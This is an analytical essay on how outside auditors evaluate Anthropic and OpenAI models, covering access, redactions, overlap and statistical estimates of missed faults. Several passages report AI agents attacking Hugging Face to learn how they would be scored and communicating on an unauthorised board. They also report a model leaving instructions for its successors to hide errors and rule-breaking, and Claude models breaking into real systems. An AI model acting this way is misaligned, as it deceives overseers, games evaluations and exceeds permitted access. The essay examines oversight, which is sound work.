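Anthropic and OpenAI each choose who examines them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two companies have had a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. That partnership aims to get more businesses to use Anthropic's tools, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

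A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developer. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. When NPR asked about the conflict, Anthropic didn't respond, and Accenture referred to press releases that didn't mention it. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report.

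Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's criteria bar evaluators from owning shares in Anthropic or depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic's fee, but a firm that helps sell a product has a reason to want it to look safe.

The nonprofit METR is funded by donations and doesn't take payment for its evaluations. Its *Updates* records commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026. METR acknowledges in *Featured Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it free use of their models. It has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It has also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with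 them.

Excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few competent auditors. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. This seems right for a field of a few dozen organisations, but it also gives readers a reason to want each auditor's ties disclosed in writing.

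OpenAI chose the interpretability company Goodfire as an auditor. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire refused, which is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. However, Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

A developer can also limit an auditor by giving it too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone make biological weapons, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio disclosed that it got only four days and reduced the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies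 "have all the bargaining power" and that only legal requirements would change this.

### What may the auditors see and publish?

In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses*). This wording leaves OpenAI to judge what is relevant.

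In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But on October 5, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*.

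Anthropic replied that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but wasn't asking to approve whole reports. The companies' main concern was that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors.

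One measure under discussion would have barred evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This might reduce leaks, but it would make it harder to find a second auditor for any developer, because there are few good ones.

Anthropic's final terms for METR were fairly generous. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic adds that Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

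The clearest contrast is with Apollo Research, which has a team of six working within OpenAI for four months.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Approved staff only; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
| What the company may cut | Material in narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
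| What the auditor may say about cuts | It may publicly question them without revealing the content | It may explain how they affect its conclusions |

Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo is allowed to say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Disclosing the refusal is much better than silence, but an employee's account of a failure that left no written record might never reach the public.

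Anthropic doesn't give every auditor the terms it gives METR. It has three levels of access, and SecureBio is on the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Auditors on the middle level can publish without approval and may publicly challenge redactions. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after its current review. Until then, SecureBio's silence deserves less weight than METR's.

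Critics of OpenAI's programme focus on access. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read Slack, the staff messaging service. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, objected that OpenAI can also set different terms for each assessor.

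OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the access covers the tools and models that matter most for key safety claims. She may be right about the claims OpenAI has chosen, but a company can also avoid embarrassment by choosing which claims outsiders check. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out.

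### When does a redaction mislead the reader?

Letting auditors disclose redactions can matter as much as limiting what developers may redact. Suppose developers in the running example could secretly remove half of all alarms, so that those reports looked clean. The chance of a fault after a clean-looking report would rise from 3.6% to 7.1%. If auditors could note that something had been removed, the chance of a fault after a clean report with no such note would return to 3.6%. After a report with a note, it would be 43.8%, the same as after an alarm.

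A note that something was redacted is less useful if redactions are routine. If developers also cut ordinary trade secrets from 30% of clean reports, a report with such a note has only a 13% chance of involving a fault. Limiting redactions to narrow categories fixed before the audit therefore helps readers, even when they can't see what was cut.

Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates in its November 2026 report on how quickly Anthropic's AI development was accelerating, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would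 worsen the risks METR was concerned about. But he accepted that "this makes it harder for others to check METR's work".

His argument for withholding the details is reasonable when applied to the public but weaker when applied to a second auditor, who could check METR's conclusions under the same duty of confidentiality.

An auditor may also soften a report without formal redaction. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack. The investigators told Reuters that they had also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings, but said that in some drafting and editing decisions they had considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

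That concern is understandable, but it means the need for future access can influence a report even if no developer ever uses a veto. The investigation also showed why auditors need to be able to push back. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the third visit, after they noticed gaps in the data.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. According to Korbak, OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends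 firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. The three warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

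OpenAI disputed this account in a statement reported in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, and said it tolerates good-faith mistakes. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

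Whichever account is right, employees may become more cautious with auditors, particularly if they don't know exactly what the three did wrong. This would affect every auditor at OpenAI, so four organisations that interview the same nervous staff could all miss the same problem, even if their methods are very different.

Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That hasn't happened so far. Two weeks after the letter, METR published vulnerabilities that it and Redwood Research had found in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in November OpenAI chose METR as one of its four assessors. But OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed.

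## Do the outside evaluators of Anthropic and OpenAI check the same things?

All four of OpenAI's outside assessments concern alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developer intends. thezvi quotes OpenAI's description of each, and Transluce has published details of its own assessment. Anthropic's outside evaluators cover a wider range of subjects, according to Reuters. METR works with both companies and has two separate projects at Anthropic.

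| Auditor | What it examines | Evidence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring records, approved staff | Four months |
| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model saved during training, records of its behaviour, monitoring records | Not stated |
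| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | The tests and their results, a handful of models with their raw reasoning, transcripts, safety case documents | Six weeks from early December |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | The models' internal computations | Not stated |
| METR, embedded at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | About what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can see | Not stated |
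| METR, separate study at Anthropic | How fast AI development is accelerating, and how much of this is due to AI | Internal test scores, company estimates, staff interviews | 11 weeks |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 risk report | More limited access than METR's | Not stated |
| Accenture's Faculty, at Anthropic | Planned: model evaluations, adversarial testing, whether models behave as intended | Not stated | Not stated |

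Hardly any of these auditors examine the same claim about the same developer. But several examine related claims, so one auditor's findings could strengthen or weaken another's.

| Pair | Shared question | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo and METR, at OpenAI | Did models misbehave in training? | Partial |
| Apollo and Transluce, at OpenAI | Would tests bring out covert misbehaviour? | Partial |
| METR and Transluce, at OpenAI | What do OpenAI's tests miss? | Partial |
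| Goodfire and the other three, at OpenAI | No specific claim in common | Division of labour |
| METR and SecureBio, at Anthropic | None | Division of labour |
| METR and Faculty, at Anthropic | Do models behave as intended? | Possible, depending on Faculty's final scope |
| METR and Anthropic's own staff | Is the risk from Anthropic's models low? | Real, but only METR is an outsider |

### Where OpenAI's auditors overlap

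Apollo will assess four claims about subversion, its term for models covertly working against their developer. The claims are that training didn't encourage subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for a broader range of misbehaviour, but only in one run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

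Suppose the training run that METR will examine rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. METR might find examples of this in the model's behaviour, and Apollo might notice that the rewards encouraged it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, Apollo will see the rewards and reasoning from some reinforcement learning runs and can question versions of the model saved partway through. But its access covers only agreed models and periods, and it isn't clear whether these include that run. If they don't, neither auditor can catch what the other missed in its own part of the training.

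A clean report on one run is also weak evidence about the others. Suppose a fault is equally likely to have arisen in any of four training runs, and an auditor with the running example's error rates examines one. A clean report would lower the chance of a fault from 10% to 8.5%, compared with 3.6% if the auditor had examined all four. OpenAI's largest run probably matters more than a typical one, so a clean report on it could lower the chance further.

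METR's work may be most useful as a check on Transluce's. METR will look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed, while Transluce will judge whether the tests cover enough. If METR finds a kind of deception that none of the tests would reveal, that is direct evidence of a gap that Transluce could easily have overlooked by studying the tests themselves. Transluce can also run some of its own tests, so it relies less on guessing what OpenAI left out.

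Transluce's findings could affect how much readers trust Apollo's. Apollo will do its own testing but also receive OpenAI's test results. If Transluce concludes that OpenAI's tests are weak, that would weaken any of Apollo's conclusions that rely on them.

Apollo's claims also depend on each other. The lack of observed subversion attempts is reassuring only if monitoring would have detected them. The chance that five independent attempts all go undetected is 1 in 100,000 if monitoring detects 90% of attempts, but about one in three if it detects 20%. Weak detection would therefore also undermine the evidence on internal use, and another auditor who relied on the same monitoring records would have the same problem.

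Goodfire could supply a different kind of evidence because it examines a model's internal computations rather than its behaviour. However, its stated purpose is to help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and it hasn't committed to testing any of the other auditors' claims. It will publish some findings, but they would provide a second opinion only if they address a claim that another auditor has examined.

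### One auditor for most of Anthropic's claims

Anthropic mostly has different evaluators check different subjects. SecureBio is reviewing what the August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons, and has published a pilot review of the same subject in the previous report. METR has reviewed the chapters on misalignment and on AI that automates research. So each chapter gets Anthropic's own assessment and one outside opinion. Faculty might add a second outside opinion on alignment, and Anthropic is also in talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

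METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Because it reviews Anthropic repeatedly, METR can remember what the company promised last time and see whether its arguments are improving. But if METR tends to underestimate some kind of risk, it may do so in all five reviews, and nobody else has reviewed most of the same material.

Because METR evaluates both companies, the same blind spot could affect what the public believes about each. Besides its alignment work, METR has stress-tested the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic and, with Redwood Research, inside OpenAI. It found new vulnerabilities in both. The two exercises make it easier to compare the companies, but neither independently checks the other's findings.

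It isn't public whether the auditors at either company may compare unpublished findings. The closest evidence is a Clubic report that METR's embedded team at Anthropic works in isolation, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't access the team's work. The isolation protects Anthropic's secrets and may stop colleagues from influencing each other's conclusions, but it also makes it harder for them to notice when two projects have found parts of the same problem.

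OpenAI's auditors would lose a lot of useful information if they couldn't talk to each other. Transluce's six weeks of work should end in mid-January, and a list of the gaps it found in OpenAI's tests would help Apollo and METR decide where to look. Until the reports are published, OpenAI may be the only party that has seen all the findings. The board committee that receives Transluce's unredacted findings could also combine them with the other auditors' findings, if it receives those in full.

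### The 2025 pilot report and its two reviews

Anthropic began publishing outside reviews of its risk arguments with a trial run. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing substantially to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Two other Anthropic employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, and METR wrote an external one.

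METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) says that Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts along with other materials, including a draft of the internal review. The draft review probably saved METR some work and pointed it to weak parts of the argument. But any agreement between the two reviews is less informative than it would have been if METR had written down its own conclusion before reading it.

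Internal and external reviewers are likely to make different mistakes. Anthropic's employees know how the company works, but loyalty to their colleagues and employer may influence them. METR was more independent but knew less about the company. It had to assume that Anthropic was answering in good faith for many claims, and it acknowledged that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

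METR's researchers also wanted outsiders to do their own risk assessments, which might consider different threats and use different methods. A reviewer who starts from the developer's report can check each step of its argument and still miss a danger that the developer never thought of. A reviewer who starts from scratch is more likely to notice it, but may take months to learn things that the developer could have explained in a day.

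### When the developer revises its report

Two later reviews show how an auditor can affect a report before readers see the final version. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the one dated February 11 and a revision METR received on March 3. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision's content, and described the differences between its two reviews in an appendix.

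In May, METR (2026) did the same with a chapter of Anthropic's February risk report. The chapter argued that Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. This time the revision wasn't enough. The updated version of METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

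This criticism doesn't mean that METR thought the risk was high. An auditor can accept a conclusion while rejecting the argument for it. In the running example, suppose Anthropic's argument had lowered a reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 3.6%. If the reader then learns that the argument provides no support, the estimate should return to 10%, and the auditor would have to find evidence of danger to raise it further.

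Publishing both versions of a review, like publishing a sealed first opinion, shows readers what the auditor objected to before the developer fixed it. A reader who sees only the revised report and a favourable review of it might think the auditor had found nothing wrong. METR did something similar for OpenAI in 2025, when it published its recommendations on safety experiments for the gpt-oss models together with OpenAI's response.

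Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6, so readers had no opinion from Apollo to compare with METR's.

### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's next report covered February to July 2026. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests to measure further progress.

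METR reviewed both chapters, but with very different access to each. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low.

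That is about as much as anyone could do with only the report. The contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) list eight claims in the chapter's main argument, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that the harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. A careful reader can tell whether the conclusion follows from these claims. But the chapter also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and checking that requires access to the models or records of their behaviour.

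The chapter also includes a review by Claude. The review may well have improved the report, since an AI model can catch inconsistencies in a long document. But it is worth very little as a second opinion on whether Claude is misaligned, because a misaligned model might write a reassuring review.

METR had much better evidence for the chapter on automated research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

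Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. In August, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that point.

METR's main study estimated that, by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the increase.

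These estimates are close enough to the threshold that careful people could disagree about whether Anthropic had reached it. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI by itself would bring the pace to 1.8 times what it was, just short of two years of progress in one. The same calculation gives 1.24 at the lower end of METR's range and 2.6 at the upper end. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't describing her own investigation, read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In its review, METR made a weaker claim about July's models. Anthropic had better models by November, so Cotra and the review could both be right.

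METR's access to unreleased models mattered because those models ruled out the interpretation that there had been one jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in the rate of progress. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue for that interpretation. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of the unreleased models between July and October. With them included, scores on Anthropic's index of model capabilities had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

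In interviews, employees who used the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. Measured progress increased far less, but that doesn't prove the estimates wrong, because research also depends on computing power and on work that AI doesn't speed up. An auditor who had only the staff's estimates, or only the test scores, would have lacked an important check on them.

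The report also changed some people's minds. According to thezvi, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

Readers can rely less on METR's estimate because its team had some internal disagreements, as Scripps News reports, and because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most convincing about AI's contribution. McCandlish defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduces. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he promised a separate analysis from Anthropic. That analysis would give readers a second estimate, but both estimates would come largely from the same internal data.

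The review also came out nearly 12 weeks after Anthropic's report. In that time, Anthropic finished training more capable models than the ones under review. If an early-warning threshold is supposed to give the company time to prepare, a second opinion three months later may come too late to help it prepare, even if the opinion is correct.

### Two accounts of the Hugging Face attack

On August 26, OpenAI and the investigators from METR and Redwood Research each published a report on the July attack. According to Fortune's coverage of the reports, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Agreement on a number like this is not very strong evidence that it is right, because both groups worked from OpenAI's records.

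The outside investigators added more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how their evaluation would be scored, rather than to steal the answers. Hiding the answers more carefully would therefore not stop agents from looking for the scoring system. The investigators' report also described how agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

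Their analysis had weaknesses that another auditor could usefully have checked. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the AI agents they relied on often produced work that was wrong, overconfident or missing key details, Mother Jones reports. He also admitted that the investigators lacked good methods for understanding what many AI agents are trying to do when they work together. A second team using similar AI agents on the same messages might well have made some of the same mistakes.

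Hugging Face was a more independent source than either report in one respect. It disclosed the attack on July 16, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. The victim of an attack has its own records, so it can notice an intrusion that is missing from the attacker's logs. But Hugging Face couldn't see the messages the agents sent each other inside OpenAI. A full investigation therefore needs both sets of records, and comparing them might reveal gaps that nobody could find from one set alone.

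California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI and alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro. OpenAI hasn't agreed to let its new auditors examine all such incidents. METR had proposed to examine internal incidents such as the Hugging Face attack, but its agreed assessment covers a single training run.

### A fault found while preparing for the auditor

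Anthropic had its own incidents in 2026, when Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company found three cases in July by having AI search roughly 141,000 transcripts.

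In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. These included a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

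METR's involvement therefore led to a correction before METR had reported anything, because Anthropic noticed that its evidence was incomplete while preparing it for METR. A second auditor that asks for the same records in a different form might have a similar effect, even if it finds no faults itself. An auditor that only receives a copy of the file prepared for the first one probably wouldn't have that effect.

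The larger search was reassuring, but Anthropic ran it itself. The filter looked for signs of internet access such as web addresses, so it could have missed an incident that left no such signs in the transcript. Auditors who keep their own records also help. The UK's AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, from its tests of Claude Mythos 5, that Anthropic's assessment of the four break-ins didn't cover.

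All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. If several auditors had bought their tests from that partner, they might all have used the faulty configuration.

### Models that two outside bodies tested

The American and British AI safety institutes provided an early example of overlap in 2024, when they jointly evaluated an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. They evaluated the model's abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as the effectiveness of its safeguards (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Because each institute ran independent tests, readers can compare two sets of results on one model, which they couldn't do if each institute had covered a different subject.

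OpenAI has tended to divide the work among its outside evaluators. For GPT-5, OpenAI says it had them test whether the model could work on its own for long periods, deceive people or avoid oversight, help plan laboratory work, and carry out cyberattacks. These tests gave the public more information about each risk than one auditor could have provided.

The outside evaluators METR and Apollo Research both tested GPT-5.6 Sol, but for mostly different things. METR's evaluation, published in June 2026, included an estimate of how long a task the model could complete, though METR warned that its figures weren't robust. Apollo's assessment, which it lists in July, covered strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo compared Sol with recent OpenAI models and with pre-release versions of Sol.

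Apollo's results could help readers interpret METR's estimate, but they could not make it more precise, because Apollo was measuring something different. If a model deliberately does badly on tests, METR's estimate of its ability will be too low, so evidence about deception is relevant to every capability test. METR's estimate also helps readers interpret Apollo's results, because a more capable model can do more damage if it deceives people. Readers need both reports to judge how dangerous Sol is.

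OpenAI also had evidence from Sol's training. UA.News reports that OpenAI found the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and rule-breaking from users. Tests of the finished model might never bring out this behaviour. The new assessments by Apollo and METR are more likely to find such problems because they include records from training.

### Does any law ask for a second auditor?

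The main American commitment to independent assessment is the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. OpenAI says it agreed under the accord to "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could keep this promise by hiring a different auditor for each control, so OpenAI's four assessments count towards it even though they barely overlap.

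Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers of the most capable models should have qualified independent evaluators test those models. There are some exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for a suitable evaluator without finding one. The code sets no minimum number of evaluators for each risk.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt more with who the auditors are than with how many a developer needs. As introduced, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving those developers some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public have a way to report their misconduct.

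A system like the one in SB 813 could have several certifiers and still give readers only one opinion about each developer. If developers can choose their certifier, they could look for a lenient one, as issuers can when shopping for a credit rating. A rule requiring a second auditor would need to specify who chooses the auditors and that both must examine the same claim. Otherwise, a developer could comply by hiring one auditor for biological weapons and another for cybersecurity.

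## When is another audit of the same thing worth its cost?

Requiring two auditors for every claim would take auditors away from claims that nobody has checked. For example, an auditor with time for one more job could either recheck claim A, which another auditor has already examined, or be the first to examine claim B.

In the running example, each claim has a 10% chance of hiding a serious fault, and each auditor misses 30% of faults. Ignoring false alarms, a first look at B finds a fault with probability

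0.1 × 0.7 = 7%

A second look at A adds something only if there is a fault, the first auditor missed it and the second finds it:

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1%

A first audit of B has a 7% chance of finding a fault, while a second audit of A has a 2.1% chance of finding one that the first missed, if the auditors' misses are independent. The second audit of A is therefore the better choice only if a missed fault in A would do more than 7 / 2.1 = 3.3 times as much harm as one in B. If the auditors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the first auditor still misses 30% of A's faults, but both miss 19.5%, so the second finds only the remaining 10.5%. This lowers the second audit's chance of finding something new to 1.05% and raises the harm threshold to 6.7 times.

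| Second auditor of claim A | Share of A's faults it adds | A's stakes must exceed B's by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Has opposite strengths to the first | 25% | 2.8 |
| Makes independent errors | 21% | 3.3 |
| Uses the same method, and some faults are harder than others | 17% | 4.1 |
| Has an error correlation of 0.5 | 10.5% | 6.7 |
| Copies the first | 0% | No factor is enough |

*Illustration: the first and third rows use the easy and hard faults from the earlier example of two auditing methods.*

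Whether a second audit is worthwhile also depends on how good the first one was. If the first auditor missed 60% of faults, an independent second look at A is worthwhile once A's stakes are 1.7 times B's. If the first auditor missed only 10%, A's stakes have to be ten times B's. A rushed audit, such as SecureBio's four-day examination of GPT-6 Astra, is therefore a good candidate for repetition. A recheck may also be quicker than a first audit. If it takes a quarter of the time, the auditor could do four rechecks in the time one first audit takes, and the factor of 3.3 falls to 0.8.

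Cost alone will rarely rule out a second audit of a leading developer. The midpoint of Brundage and colleagues' estimate for the lightest grade of audit is $450,000. At that price, first audits in the running example would cost about $6 million per fault found. Second audits would cost $21 million per additional fault if they were independent and $43 million if they were correlated. A serious fault in a widely used model could easily do more than $43 million in damage.

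### Estimating what nobody has found

These calculations require the first auditor's miss rate. Readers usually don't know it, but they can estimate it from two overlapping audits, using a method biologists developed to count wild animals.

To estimate the number of fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them and puts them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half the fish in the lake. This is capture–recapture. With auditors, a fault that both of them report is like a marked fish that the biologist catches again. If the auditors find n1 and n2 faults, with m in common, the estimated total is

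N = n1 × n2 / m

Suppose one auditor finds 12 faults and another finds 10, with 6 in common. The second auditor found half of the first auditor's faults. If it also found half of all the faults, there are 20 in total. The two auditors have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain. If they had only 2 faults in common, the estimated total would be 60. They would have found 20 of these, so about 40 would remain.

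The estimate of how many faults remain depends on the faults that both auditors found, so the duplicated work isn't wasted. A regulator might reasonably move on to another claim if the estimate is 4, but should probably order a third audit if it is 40.

The formula assumes that both auditors examined the same version of the system and worked without seeing each other's findings. The auditors can differ in skill, but every fault must be equally easy for a given auditor to find. Somebody also has to recognise when two reports describe the same fault. If a reader mistook one of the 2 shared faults for two different ones, the estimated number of faults remaining would rise from 40 to 99. False alarms also inflate the estimate, because a fault that one auditor imagined is unlikely to appear in the other's report.

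Shared blind spots make the estimate too low because they increase the overlap, which makes both auditors look more thorough than they are. Suppose there are 100 faults, 50 easy to find and 50 hard, and each auditor finds 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. Each finds 70 faults, and they have 53 in common, mostly easy ones. The formula gives 70 × 70 / 53, or about 92 faults. Together the auditors have found 87, so about 5 seem to remain, but the true number is 13.

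The formula instead overestimates the number of remaining faults if the auditors have opposite strengths. If the faults that are hard for one are easy for the other, they find 45 faults in common and 95 altogether. It estimates that 14 remain, when there are only 5. Faults that neither auditor's method can detect don't affect the estimate, however many there are.

### How well does capture–recapture work?

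Software engineers have tried a version of this since 1972, when Mills proposed planting artificial faults in a program and counting how many the testers found. If testers find 8 of 10 planted faults and 12 real ones, they have probably found about 80% of the real ones, so about 3 remain undiscovered. Critics objected that planted faults are often much easier to find than natural ones, which would make the estimate of remaining faults too low. Faults planted in AI audits could have the same problem.

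Eick and colleagues instead used the overlap between inspectors' findings to estimate the total number of faults. They introduced this method, capture–recapture, to software inspection in 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, 2004). Inspectors searched design documents separately before meeting to discuss them. Nobody knew how many faults the documents contained, so Eick and colleagues asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but they would have been unaware of any faults they had all missed.

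Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) ran a stricter test in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. They used eight requirements documents with 15 to 29 known faults each, which six to eight software professionals at NASA had inspected separately. They combined the inspectors' results into different teams of two to six and compared the teams' estimates with the true number of faults.

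The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, none of the six formulas Briand and colleagues tried was accurate enough to be useful. With three inspectors, the best formula typically estimated 27% fewer faults than there were. The formulas that came closest on average occasionally produced estimates several times too high. For four or more inspectors, they recommend a formula that allows for some faults being harder to find than others, but few AI developers will have four auditors examining one claim.

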